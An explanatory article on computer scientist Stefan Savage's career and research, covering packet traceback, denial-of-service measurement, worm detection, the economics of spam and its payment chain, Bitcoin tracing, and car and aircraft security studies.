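# Stefan Savage: his career, his research on attackers and defenses, and his statements on AI

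## Career, and the early work on tracing and measuring network attacks

Stefan Savage, born in Paris in 1969, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, San Diego. He uses measurement to study where attackers' traffic comes from, how they earn money, what an attack costs them and which defenses reduce the harm. According to UC San Diego (2016), brand owners, card networks and banks used his group's findings to close merchant accounts that spammers depended on, and carmakers fixed flaws that could have let a remote attacker disable a car's brakes. Alexander Wolf, then president of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, credited Savage with getting researchers to ask how to "impede the fundamental support structure of an attacker".

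Savage has a bachelor's degree in applied history from Carnegie Mellon University and a doctorate in computer science from the University of Washington, where he studied under Brian Bershad and Tom Anderson. The MacArthur Foundation dates the degrees to 1991 and 2002. He joined the faculty of UC San Diego in 2000. There he co-directs the Center for Networked Systems and, according to the university's page *Stefan Savage, CNS Co-Director*, the Center for Evidence-based Security Research, a joint effort with the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. He also co-founded Asta Networks, which sold a product to defend against denial-of-service floods, and was its chief scientist. The company no longer exists, according to his home page, *Stefan Savage*.

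Savage has worked repeatedly with three collaborators. Geoffrey Voelker, also a computer scientist at San Diego, has written papers with him since at least 2001. Vern Paxson, a specialist in internet measurement and intrusion detection, worked at the Berkeley institute and later at UC Berkeley. Tadayoshi Kohno, who worked with Savage on car security, earned a PhD at San Diego in 2006, taught at the University of Washington until 2025 and is now at Georgetown University.

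Savage received the $175,000 ACM Prize in Computing for 2015, then called the ACM-Infosys Foundation Award, for research that treats attacks and attackers as parts of one technological, social and economic system. His 2017 MacArthur Fellowship recognized a similar range of work, from defenses against worms and floods to car security and the business of spam. He and his colleagues also received a Golden Goose Award, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science administers, in 2021 for the car research. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2022.

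### Packets, false addresses and the habit of trust

The internet moves data in packets, small blocks that each carry a header with the sender's address and the destination's. Routers, which relay packets between networks, need only the destination address. The sending computer fills in the sender's address, and often nothing along the way checks it. A spoofed address is a false sender's address used to hide where a packet came from.

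Spoofing matters most in a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to make a computer or network unusable, often by flooding it with traffic. The victim sees packets that appear to come from everywhere. Attackers strengthen a flood by sending it from many hijacked machines at once. A set of such machines under one operator's control is called a botnet. Some attackers take over machines one by one, but a worm, a program that copies itself from one vulnerable computer to the next, spreads without human help.

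Savage came to security research unintentionally, while measuring network traffic. To measure it in both directions, he needed someone at the other end to help, which was impractical at scale. In UC San Diego's *Outhacking the hackers* (2018), he recalled wondering whether he could manipulate the network's protocols so that the far computer did the measuring without anyone there agreeing to it. Sting, a tool he published in 1999, did this by exploiting quirks of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, to infer packet loss in both directions from one end of a connection. The same year, his team showed that such manipulation could also be hostile, because a receiver that breaks TCP's rules can escape the limits meant to share out a crowded link and so crowd out everyone else. He said the experience showed him how much of the internet "depends on everyone following norms", with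 few checks on whether they do.

### Tracing a flood back through the network

The source address is a norm of this kind, and in 2000 a victim had no good way to trace packets that carried a false one. The victim could telephone its internet provider and describe the attack packets. An engineer would then work out which incoming link they arrived on, and the next provider upstream had to do the same, while the attack was still running. Many of the people involved had no financial reason to help.

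Savage, Wetherall and colleagues (2000), in *Practical Network Support for IP Traceback*, proposed that routers mark packets so that a victim could reconstruct an attack's path alone, even after the attack had ended. Flooding attacks knocked out Yahoo, eBay and E*Trade that February, and Savage wrote in a note on the 10th that the topic had suddenly become somewhat relevant, "a strange experience as a researcher". claffy (2000), in *!white.house, !panacea, new traceback paper from stefan savage*, forwarded the note to a mailing list of network operators, with a warning that the team was exploring the problem and not yet proposing a complete implementation.

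The simplest way to record a packet's path is for every router to append its address to every packet. The victim can then read the whole path from one packet, but packets grow in transit and appending the addresses is too much work for the routers. A less demanding method reserves one field in each packet, which each router overwrites with its own address with probability p. A mark from a router d steps away reaches the victim only if that router writes it and the d − 1 routers after it don't overwrite it, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^(d−1). The victim therefore receives more marks from nearer routers and can work out the routers' order from the counts.

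This works badly in practice. An attacker can put a false address in the field before sending a packet, and the address passes all d routers unchanged with probability (1 − p)^d. The false address is rarer than the farthest router's genuine mark only if p is above one half, but then marks from distant routers rarely reach the victim. At p = 0.51 and 15 steps, the victim needs more than 42,000 packets on average to see the farthest router once. The method is also unreliable when two attackers send at once, because two routers at the same distance produce the same counts.

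The solution that Savage and colleagues settled on marks links between routers:

1. With probability p, a router writes its address into a "start" field and sets a distance counter to zero.
2. If the next router does not start a mark of its own, it sees the zero, writes its address into an "end" field and raises the counter by one. The packet now names a link.
3. Each later router that leaves the mark alone adds one to the counter.
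4. The victim collects many marked packets, sorts the links by distance and joins them end to end, starting from itself.

The counter prevents simple forgery because every router on the path must increase it, so an attacker can't make an invented link appear closer to the victim than the attacker is. The attacker can still invent links that appear farther away, and the victim has to filter those out by other means.

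How many packets does this take? Savage and colleagues made the cautious assumption that every router's mark is as rare as the farthest one's. Waiting for a full set then becomes the coupon collector's problem: how many draws does it take to get at least one of each of d equally likely coupons? The answer is roughly d ln(d). A packet supplies a coupon with probability at least d·p(1 − p)^(d−1), and dividing the first quantity by the second gives the bound on the expected number of packets:

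ln(d) / (p(1 − p)^(d−1))

If p = 1/10 and the attacker is ten routers away, 0.9^9 is about 0.387, the denominator is 0.0387, ln(10) is 2.303, and the bound is about 59 packets. Savage and colleagues gave 75 for the same case because they kept a small constant from the coupon-collector formula that the bound omits. The difference hardly matters when a flood delivers hundreds or thousands of packets a second.

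Finding space for the marks was the harder problem, because two addresses and a counter need 72 bits and the packet header had none to spare. The team used a 16-bit field normally used to reassemble packets that have been split in transit, which measurements at the time put at under 0.25% of traffic. To save space, they combined the two router addresses into one with the exclusive-or operation. The last router's address arrives uncombined, so the victim can use it to recover the next address, then use that one to recover the address before it, and so on back along the path. They then added an error check, cut the result into eight fragments and sent one fragment per marked packet. This raises the number of packets needed to trace a ten-router path to just under 1,300 at p = 1/25. In a simulator, with 1,000 runs at each path length, most paths took between one and two thousand packets, and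 even the longest very probably took fewer than four thousand.

The scheme's greatest weakness also comes from the fragments. When many machines attack at once, the victim holds fragments from many links at the same distance and cannot tell which belong together. With the settings the team implemented, ten attackers on fully separate ten-link paths would force the victim to try roughly a billion combinations. Savage and colleagues acknowledged "serious limitations" against large distributed attacks. Later researchers on packet marking raised the same objection, and some added a map of the network to reduce the search. Park and Lee (2001) also showed that forged marks can impede the tracing.

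The scheme appears never to have been deployed on the public internet. The published tests were all simulations, and a year later Savage and two co-authors described filtering as the most widely deployed answer to spoofing. With filtering, a provider's router drops packets whose source address does not belong to the customer sending them. Even a working traceback would have led to machines rather than people, since the computers that send a flood are often victims themselves.

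### Counting attacks from stray replies

In 2000, nobody knew how common these attacks were. Providers kept their data private, and the only current public figures came from a survey of security professionals. Savage and his colleagues found a way to estimate this by accident, when they noticed unsolicited packets arriving at the San Diego campus and worked out that they were side effects of attacks elsewhere.

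The method also depends on machines following norms. Much attack software chose a new random source address for each packet. The victim could not distinguish false requests from real ones, so it replied to all of them, and the replies went to the false addresses. Because those addresses were random, the replies scattered evenly across the internet. Paxson, who had noticed the effect independently, called it backscatter. Anyone who monitored a large enough block of addresses would receive a fair sample of the replies, and could identify the victim as the sender of each one.

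In *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity* (2001), Moore, Voelker and Savage monitored a lightly used block of 2^24 addresses, 1/256 of the 2^32 that exist. An attack of m packets should therefore produce about m/256 replies in the block, and the rate of an attack is about 256 times the rate at which replies arrive. For example, ten stray replies a second from one victim imply about 2,560 attack packets a second. To filter out noise, the team ignored any burst that had fewer than 100 replies or lasted less than a minute, so an attack had to involve about 25,000 packets to be counted.

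In three traces of about a week each, in February 2001, they counted 12,805 attacks on more than 5,000 victims. Half of the attacks lasted less than ten minutes and 90% less than an hour, though dozens ran for days. To judge severity, the team estimated the packet rate for each victim under attack in each one-minute period. In 46% of these cases the rate was at least 500 packets a second, which experiments had shown was enough to overwhelm an unprotected server. The highest rate exceeded 679,000 packets a second. The targets included Amazon and Hotmail, but also many home computers on dial-up and cable lines, which led the team to suspect that people were using floods to pursue personal grudges. Hosts in Romania, a country with a fairly poor network, were attacked nearly as often as those in the entire .com domain.

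Two checks supported the conclusion that the unexpected packets came from attacks, although random probing by hackers could also send such packets into an empty block. First, about 80% of the attacks, and 98% of the packets, consisted of reply types that provoke no answer, which makes them useless for probing. Second, Paxson supplied a record from three much smaller networks in northern California over the same weeks. For 98% of the victims in Paxson's data, the larger data set had a matching entry at the same time. This match is strong evidence because the two sets of monitors had only the random scatter in common.

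The count is almost certainly too low. Where a provider filtered spoofed packets, the false addresses might never fall in the monitored block. Attacks bounced off third parties use the victim's address as the source, not random ones, so they produce no scattered replies to detect. Congestion near the victim also causes replies to be lost. The method detects only spoofed floods, so its coverage depends on attackers continuing to spoof at random. *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2006) extended the study to 22 traces from 2001 through 2004.

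### Slammer, and recognizing a new worm

A block of unused addresses can also reveal worms, because a worm that picks its targets at random will try some of those addresses. Researchers call such a block a network telescope. Savage was one of six researchers who used several network telescopes to reconstruct the outbreak of Slammer, a worm that appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch already existed.

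Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. Code Red, a 2001 worm, had taken about 37 minutes to double. After roughly three minutes, Slammer was probing more than 55 million addresses a second and overloading the network links it needed to spread. It still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

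Slammer spread so quickly because it fit in a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase. Code Red, by contrast, had to open a connection to each target and spent most of its time waiting for an answer. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted bank machines, airline flights and an emergency call center's data terminals.

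The speed estimate is more certain than the count of victims. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true total was higher because a bug in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever probing the monitored blocks. They could clearly establish that human defenders responded too late. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) points out that this did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected.

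Defenders at the time stopped a new worm by capturing a copy, having an expert find a string of bytes unique to it (a signature), and loading the signature into filters. This took hours or days, but simulations suggested that the signature for a worm like Slammer had to be ready within five minutes, and perhaps within one. In *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (2004), Singh, Estan, Savage and colleagues described Earlybird, a system they built to find signatures without an expert or any prior knowledge of the worm.

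Earlybird detects worms by two traits they can hardly avoid. Some of a worm's code stays the same from copy to copy, and the copies travel from many machines to many others. Ordinary traffic seldom has both traits. A password prompt, for example, may repeat thousands of times, but between the same two computers. Earlybird hashes 40-byte strings from passing packets, together with the number of the service the packets are addressed to. When a string has appeared more than three times within a minute, the system starts counting the distinct addresses that send and receive it. Once both counts pass 30, it reports the string as a probable worm and writes a filter rule.

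Checking every string would have overloaded the processor, so Earlybird examines only one in 64. It selects strings by their hash values, so a given string is either always tracked or always ignored. Making a new selection for each packet would miss most repetitions. A worm with 400 unchanging bytes, the fewest of any worm known at the time, contains so many overlapping strings that the chance of tracking at least one is 99.64%.

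The team ran Earlybird for eight months on a part of the San Diego campus network that served about 5,000 computers. It caught every worm outbreak reported on public security mailing lists in that time, and it produced signatures for several worms before anyone had published one. Kibvu.B, in May 2004, was the subtlest. In the 40 minutes after it first appeared, it made only 37 attempts to infect 30 machines, just enough to reach the threshold. Forty minutes would be too slow for Slammer, but faster worms reach the threshold sooner, and on recorded traffic Earlybird needed at most five seconds to find Slammer's signature. Lowering the threshold from 30 addresses to two cut that to one second, but Earlybird then reported about a hundred times as many strings, most of them probably harmless.

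False alarms were the method's main drawback, even at the higher setting. Standard phrases in email and web headers caused more than 2,000 of them, which the team suppressed with a list of known exceptions. Spam also caused false alarms, as did popular files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which many computers send identical pieces to many others. The idea still went into commercial use. George Varghese, a co-author, co-founded the company NetSift based on it, and Savage helped develop some of the technology. Cisco bought NetSift in 2005.

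Singh and colleagues expected worm writers to adapt. A worm that rewrites its own code with each copy leaves little for Earlybird to match, though they thought many such disguises would themselves contain a fixed part. They worried more about encryption, because a network monitor cannot read a worm sent over an encrypted connection, and they had no remedy for this.

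## How spam and online crime make money, and where they can be stopped

By 2006 Savage, Paxson and Voelker had spent years working on worms and floods. They had many technical successes, but "the world wasn't getting any more secure", as Savage put it in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage On the Spam Payment Trail* (2011). Around that time they saw how widely people traded stolen card numbers, hijacked accounts and email lists online, and realized how much of the problem was driven by profit. Savage was also reading a history of the drug war that attributed the failure to cut supply to a poor understanding of the economics of drug distribution. He came to think security researchers understood their adversaries just as poorly.

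An attacker who wants money depends on a value chain, meaning all the steps and suppliers needed to turn an attack into money. Someone who sells pills through spam needs hijacked computers to send the email, a domain name, a web server, a bank that will take card payments and a supplier to ship the goods. The argument that Savage and his colleagues built on this runs roughly as follows:

1. Spam and similar attacks continue because they make a profit.
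2. A defense therefore reduces them only if it raises the attacker's costs or cuts the attacker's income.
3. Losing a resource costs the attacker the price of a replacement, plus the income lost in the meantime.
4. Defenders should therefore look for the resource with the highest switching cost (the time and money needed to replace it) that they can take away cheaply.

The first premise leaves out attackers who want something other than money. The others require figures that almost nobody outside the business had in 2006.

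### Measuring sales from inside a botnet

The team first wanted to measure the conversion rate, the share of spam messages sent that end in a sale. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) found a way to count the orders from spam that criminals were already sending, rather than sending their own.

The team used Storm, a large botnet with three tiers. "Worker" machines sent the spam, a few master servers controlled them, and "proxy" machines passed messages between the two. Any infected computer that was reachable from the internet could become a proxy, so the team infected eight of its own virtual machines and let them become proxies. When a worker requested a job, the master server sent back a message template, a list of email addresses and a list of web links. The team's software replaced the links as they passed through its proxies, so the spam advertised the team's sites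 instead of the criminals'.

One site was a near-perfect copy of the pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page before they could enter a name or card number. The other imitated a fake postcard site that Storm used to infect new machines. It replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back once and then quit.

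The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008, with these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the copied pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempts to check out | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The 347,590,389 messages led to 28 sales, or about one for every 12.4 million messages. Mail servers accepted only a quarter of the messages, and about one in 7,900 of those led to a visit. One in 376 visitors tried to buy something. The team couldn't say how many messages reached an inbox, because every mail provider filters differently. The fake postcards did much better. In the larger of those two campaigns, about one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program.

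The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88. The team estimated that its proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign at around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. That is a decent business, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM researcher had claimed for Storm's spam. The sales also looked too small to pay someone else to send the spam, which would have cost over $25,000, about ten times the sales, at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy for themselves, partly because the pharmacy spam and the infection spam went to nearly identical mixes of email domains. If so, their profit margin may have been thin enough that a new defense could hurt the business.

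These figures are rough. With only 28 events, chance alone could plausibly have produced anything from about 19 to 40. Some of the 28 who clicked "Checkout" might also have backed out or had their cards refused. Savage thought the larger error made the figures too low. Real spammers discard their domain names quickly, before they are blacklisted, but the team kept its own for much longer, so filters probably blocked more of its messages. The revenue estimate also leaves out repeat customers. Kanich and colleagues strongly warned other researchers against applying their rates to any other kind of spam.

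### The ethics of joining a criminal system

Lawyers could tell the team whether part of the experiment was clearly illegal, but no one could certify that it was legal. After getting several opinions, the team adopted its own ethical rule that its intervention must cause no more harm than doing nothing would have. Storm's design made this rule easier to follow because workers that lost one proxy quickly switched to another, so the same people would have received the same spam anyway. Those who clicked on a link the team had altered reached a safer site. Because of the rule, the team did not try to take over the entire botnet, though it had broken a private key that would, in principle, have let it do so.

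The rule addresses harm but not consent, and nobody who clicked knew they were part of a study. Savage admitted that his team, like most of the field, knew little about the university boards that review research on people. In 2008 a public dispute broke out over another group's unreviewed study of Tor, an anonymity network. Savage and Paxson then wrote a proposal for work they had mostly finished, with "an explicit mea culpa". The boards eventually approved it without conditions.

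Other people found the experiment hard to tell from a crime. The domain registrar GoDaddy suspended the team's domains after spam recipients complained. Savage needed almost two hours on the phone to get staff at another registrar, Tucows, to believe his explanation. The most serious mistake involved the FBI. The team had already shared what it knew with the agents investigating Storm, but didn't tell them it was about to start changing links. Other investigators then traced the harmless program to San Diego and suspected the team of working with Storm's operators. The two sides cleared up the misunderstanding at a conference, but Savage learned that papers had already been drafted for a raid on the department's machine room.

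### Three banks

*Spamalytics* estimated what spam earned, but did not identify the supplier whose loss would hurt a spammer most. By then most spammers no longer sold goods themselves but worked on commission, typically 30–50% of each sale, for "affiliate programs" that ran the online stores, took the payments and arranged the shipping.

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam in late 2010. They visited the advertised sites automatically, grouped pages that looked alike, and identified 45 programs and store brands selling pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They did much of the checking by hand, and Savage looked at tens of thousands of pages himself.

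To find out who handled the money, the team had to make purchases. Every card payment passes through an acquiring bank, which accepts it on the merchant's behalf, and detailed card records identify that bank. Ordinary prepaid cards seldom came with such records, and Savage had given up on getting them when Chris Kanich, then a PhD student, cold-called card companies until one agreed to help. The team attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorized, 56 went through and 49 arrived. It bought only non-prescription remedies from the pharmacies, and only products for which it already had a license from the software stores. No affiliate program received more than $277. Levchenko and colleagues acknowledged that they were giving money to possible criminals, but judged the amounts small compared with the value of the findings.

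The 76 authorized payments went through 13 banks. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts, served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. That figure is a share of spam volume, not sales, and it assumes that a program used the same bank for all its sites, which was true in the test purchases with two exceptions. One reader later complained that about a hundred purchases were too few for statistics, but Kanich replied that they weren't a random sample. The team had chosen them to cover as many programs as possible.

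A single Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but it was a poor target because a spammer could buy a new domain elsewhere for under a dollar. Web hosting was just as easy to replace, with hijacked Asian computers selling for $5–10 per thousand. Merchant accounts were harder to replace. Few banks would knowingly take spammers as customers, and the team could not find even a middleman who would open an account in less than five days.

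Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of online payment to the acquiring banks that served spammers. A few test purchases would be enough to keep the list of those acquiring banks current, and the issuers could update it faster than a merchant could open a new account. American issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

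### Objections, and what happened next

In *Spam as a Business*, a post on a widely read security blog, Schneier (2011) agreed that targeting the banks was promising. Many commenters were less convinced, and Savage replied to several of them.

Other banks might step in, and Paul Crowley pointed out that nobody knew whether they were much less suitable for spammers or only slightly less. Savage replied that the number of banks mattered less than the time and money it took to build a relationship with one. A new bank would show up in the next test purchase, and card issuers could block it long before the merchant found another. He conceded that he didn't know whether the issuers had any incentive to do so. The team had some early evidence for his view. In four months of further purchases, many programs had changed banks, but they had mostly moved within the same small set, and only one new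 bank appeared.

A commenter calling himself Impossibly Stupid doubted that sales drove spam. He argued that spam could keep flowing as long as new hopefuls kept paying to send it, even if most of them lost money. Savage replied that customers' payments were the system's only source of funding, which the commenter called an unsupported claim. Kanich granted part of the point, since Storm's pharmacy campaign would have lost money if its owners had hired someone to send the spam. The objection is hard to dismiss on the Storm data alone, but it weakens the argument for targeting banks less, because the stores still needed a way to take customers' money.

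Savage agreed that some spam sells nothing. Spammers who talk up a stock, for example, make their money when its price moves, so they don't need a merchant account. But he said that stopping all spam "can't be the rational goal", and that defenders should look for the cheapest way to reduce it to an acceptable level.

The question about other banks was soon tested in practice. Brand owners, payment companies and the White House had been negotiating since 2010 over a faster way to act against sellers of counterfeits, so the idea didn't come from the San Diego team alone. Under the new arrangements, a brand owner could make a test purchase and send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to fix the problem or face fines. Visa also tightened its rules in June 2011, classing online pharmacies as high-risk and naming the sale of counterfeit goods as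 an example of an illegal transaction.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked the effects by placing orders with 40 pharmacy and software programs over two years. Of their 676 attempts, 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also explained that losing an account hurts so much because banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A program that took in $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 tied up at any time, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account over a crime.

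Until November 2011, four banks handled nearly all purchases of pirated software. Then one large software maker began a systematic campaign of complaints, and the sellers went through eleven new banks while more and more orders failed. One program, The Software Sellers, completed one order out of 25. McCoy and colleagues called the result the "decimation" of counterfeit software sales by credit card. Pharmacies faced less carefully run campaigns and held up better, though some programs closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

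Other banks did step in, but not reliably enough to save the software sellers. The evidence is harder to interpret because a Latvian bank that several software programs used collapsed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons. Some sellers had also become better at spotting test purchases, so a refused order didn't always mean the seller had lost its bank. McCoy and colleagues checked their conclusions against forums and program news pages, where sellers described their troubles to one another.

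Savage and his colleagues were right that merchants' banks were the weak point but wrong about who would put pressure on them. *Click Trajectories* had predicted that such pressure would be too slow, and Savage had told Schneier's readers that Visa and MasterCard couldn't enforce American law abroad. The card networks instead used their own contracts and fines to put pressure on the banks.

### Bitcoin, where there is no bank to pressure

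Criminals who lose access to card payments may look for a system without an acquiring bank. Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in 2009, has none, and its payments can't be reversed. Users appear only as addresses, strings of characters that anyone can create for free. In 2012 FBI analysts warned that this would make criminals hard to identify. But Bitcoin also keeps a public record of every payment. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), by Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, used that record to work out which addresses belonged to the same user.

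Their method uses the way Bitcoin payments work to infer which addresses belong to the same user. A user can combine money from several addresses in one payment but must sign for each of them, so addresses that fund the same payment probably have one owner. Users must also spend each sum they have received in full, like a banknote, and get any excess back as change. Wallet software often created a new address for the change. If a payment goes to one address that has appeared before and one that never has, the new one is probably the payer's own.

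Suppose Alice has 3 bitcoins at address A and 2 at address B, and pays a shop 4 bitcoins at its usual address, S. Ignoring fees, the public record shows 5 bitcoins leaving A and B together, with 4 going to S and 1 to a new address, C. The first rule puts A and B in one group, and the second adds C. If Alice later spends from C and another address, D, in one payment, D joins the group.

To identify who owned such groups of addresses, the researchers made 344 transactions of their own with exchanges, online wallets, shops, gambling sites and other services, and noted the addresses that each one used. Once they knew who owned one address, they knew who owned its whole group. If they had bought something from the shop and paid at S, they would know that the owner of A, B, C and D had paid that shop 4 bitcoins. If A had received its money from a known exchange, an agency with subpoena power could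 ask the exchange for the customer's identity.

The first rule fails when several people agree to fund one payment jointly, because it treats them as one person. The second fails if the shop uses a new address for each sale and Alice's change returns to an old one, because the shop's address then looks like her change. A single mistake can merge two users' entire histories. An early version of the change rule wrongly grouped several major services together, including the exchange Mt. Gox and the drug market Silk Road, and the researchers had to tighten it.

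Meiklejohn and colleagues applied the method to about 16 million transactions and 12 million addresses, including those involved in major thefts and the breakup of a large Silk Road wallet. Anyone moving large sums eventually had to use one of a few big exchanges to convert them into ordinary money, and the researchers could often trace the coins that far. They concluded that Bitcoin as it existed in 2013 was unattractive for large-scale money laundering.

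Tracing money doesn't return it, however, and smaller crimes can still be profitable. In *Give and Take* (2024), Savage and several colleagues measured conversion rates for giveaway scams, in which a scammer promises to send back more cryptocurrency than the victim puts in. About one in 1,000 scam tweets produced a victim, as did four in every 100,000 views of a scam livestream. Those rates are far higher than Storm's, but they are only loosely comparable because one tweet can reach many people and most of Storm's messages reached nobody. A few hundred victims lost about $4.6 million in total. They couldn't dispute the charge as card customers could, and the scammers had no merchant account to lose.

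## Cars and aircraft: what can be attacked and who would do it

Unlike sending spam, disabling a stranger's brakes usually isn't profitable, so an attacker's likely profit is a poor guide to how often anyone will try it. For cars and aircraft, Savage separates capability, which is whether someone could carry out an attack and how much money, time and skill it would take, from intent, which is whether anyone wants to. He made nearly the same distinction in a 2016 KPBS radio interview, *UCSD Computer Science Professor Honored For Work To Deter Hackers*, where he called car hacking a continuing risk but said that the threat is "someone who wants to do it".

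### Cars as computer networks

Savage and Kohno became interested in cars around 2009, when they noticed that manufacturers were adding computers to almost everything. Cars were a good choice partly because the change was still under way. Savage told Bigelow (2011), in *Xconomist of the Week*, that this left much more room to influence how security was introduced. The team bought some cars and had students take them apart.

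A luxury car of that period contained up to 70 small computers, which ran the engine, brakes, lights, radio and much else. They exchanged messages over shared wires, called buses, which let the car tighten the seat belts when it predicted a crash or turn up the radio as it sped up. But the messages carried no proof of their source, so a brake computer that received a properly formed command had no good way to check whether it came from another part of the car or from a laptop plugged into it.

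A 2010 UC San Diego news release about the paper *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* lists Savage and Kohno as leaders of the first study. Their team connected a computer to a car's internal network and tested what it could control, in the laboratory and on the road. The team could stop the engine and apply or release individual brakes, whatever the driver did with the pedal. Savage later told UC San Diego that this initial work took more than a year and over $1 million in funding.

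Critics replied that the study assumed too much, because an attacker who can get inside a car to connect a computer can also cut the brake lines, which is quicker. The team called this criticism justifiable and designed its next study to answer it.

### Getting in from outside

In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011) looked for ways an attacker could compromise a mass-produced, moderately priced sedan without touching it. They distinguished technical capability, the knowledge needed to build a working attack, from operational capability, the means to deliver it to a particular car. An attacker can gain the technical knowledge by studying another car of the same model.

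They sorted the possible routes by how close the attacker had to come, and found at least one that worked in each group:

- Through an intermediary: the team took over a device that mechanics plug into cars for diagnosis, and could then attack any car connected to it. A specially altered song on a CD also worked.
- By short-range radio: they exploited a flaw in the Bluetooth system for hands-free calls, and could connect to it without the driver's help.
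- By long-range radio: they called the car's built-in cell phone and took control by playing sounds down the line. This worked from any distance.

Each route gave access to the internal network, which made everything the 2010 study had shown possible. In one test the team compromised two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent both a single command over the internet. For safety, the command only made their audio systems chime.

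This answers the objection about access, at least for the car they tested. The paper did not establish how far the same flaws extended to other models, though it noted that manufacturers tend to build many models on a few common designs. In 2018 Savage said that his team could have disabled the brakes of several million American cars in 2010.

Checkoway and colleagues then considered who would want to carry out these attacks. They mentioned terrorists or a hostile state disabling the brakes of many cars at once, but called such scenarios "highly speculative" because they had no experience with them. They focused on theft and spying, two motives they understood better.

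The researchers built a complete theft attack in which one person remotely unlocks and starts the car, and an accomplice with no technical skill drives it away. In their test, the accomplice only drove back and forth because the team didn't want to break the steering lock. They also described how a thief might turn this into a business. The thief could compromise as many cars as possible, have each one report its location and model, and sell access to other thieves who want a particular kind of car in a particular neighborhood. Crime involving home computers had already developed this way, from individual break-ins to markets where criminals rent out hijacked machines.

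To demonstrate spying, the team recorded conversations inside the car and tracked its location. Someone who wanted to eavesdrop on Google's executives, for example, could look for expensive compromised cars in the company's parking lot at 10 a.m. and see where those cars were at 7 p.m.

By 2018 criminals were breaking into cars electronically and stealing from them, but Savage knew of no cyberattack on a car's safety outside research. This fits the team's earlier guess about motives, since the attacks that appeared were the profitable ones.

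### What carmakers and governments did

Neither paper named the manufacturer, which later reports identified as General Motors. The team disclosed the 2011 results to the industry and government, and wrote that many of the specific flaws already had fixes or soon would.

Fixing the listed flaws would not prevent new ones, because of the way companies built cars. Nearly all the flaws sat where one organization's software met another's. Carmakers bought finished electronic parts from suppliers much as they bought mechanical ones, and often never saw the source code. Each supplier tested its own part, but nobody could easily check one supplier's assumptions about another's part. The cell phone attack worked because the modem software allowed much larger messages than the receiving program was written to handle.

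Checkoway and colleagues thought carmakers had also had little reason to worry before, since anyone close enough to tamper with an unconnected car could do plenty of damage by hand. They compared carmakers with the PC industry, which didn't take security seriously until there were high-profile attacks. They recommended ordinary precautions, such as refusing Bluetooth connections the driver hasn't asked for and never accepting data over an incoming phone call.

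According to Savage, by March 2016 General Motors had 100 people working full-time on car security, the US Department of Transportation had taken up the issue, and standards were in place. His studies were one cause of this. Another was a remote attack on a Jeep that Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed in the summer of 2015, after which Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. *Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015), by two researchers from San Diego, one of whom had helped lead the 2010 study, starts from that attack. Foster had also found that some of the add-on devices drivers buy to connect their cars to the internet had little or no security, a problem carmakers can't fix by securing their own parts.

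Binding rules took longer, and the European Union has applied UN Regulation No. 155 to all new cars only since July 2024. The regulation requires manufacturers to show how they manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, where the 2011 study had found the structural problem. The US Department of Transportation's guidance for carmakers, revised in 2022, is voluntary.

### A device for the Boeing 737

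Aircraft also connect their computers with buses, and the most common type, ARINC 429, is much older than anything in the cars. Engineers designed it in 1977 for safety and reliability, before many people worried about deliberate attacks. According to *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020), the standard has had no major revision since 1980. It provides no way to check who sent a message, so equipment will accept data from anyone with physical access to the wires. A message has room for only 19 bits of data, which is usually too few to include a secure code proving its origin.

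*Triton* (Crow, Farinholt and colleagues, 2019) describes a testbed that Savage and his colleagues built to study real aircraft electronics. It runs several aircraft systems together, so researchers can see how an attack on one affects the others and whether it could endanger a flight. Parts for the 737 were easy to find. Kirill Levchenko, a member of the team, told USENIX (2019) that the parts came from eBay and from dealers who resell equipment from dismantled planes. The market for used parts is smaller for newer aircraft, such as the Boeing 777, which makes them harder to study this way.

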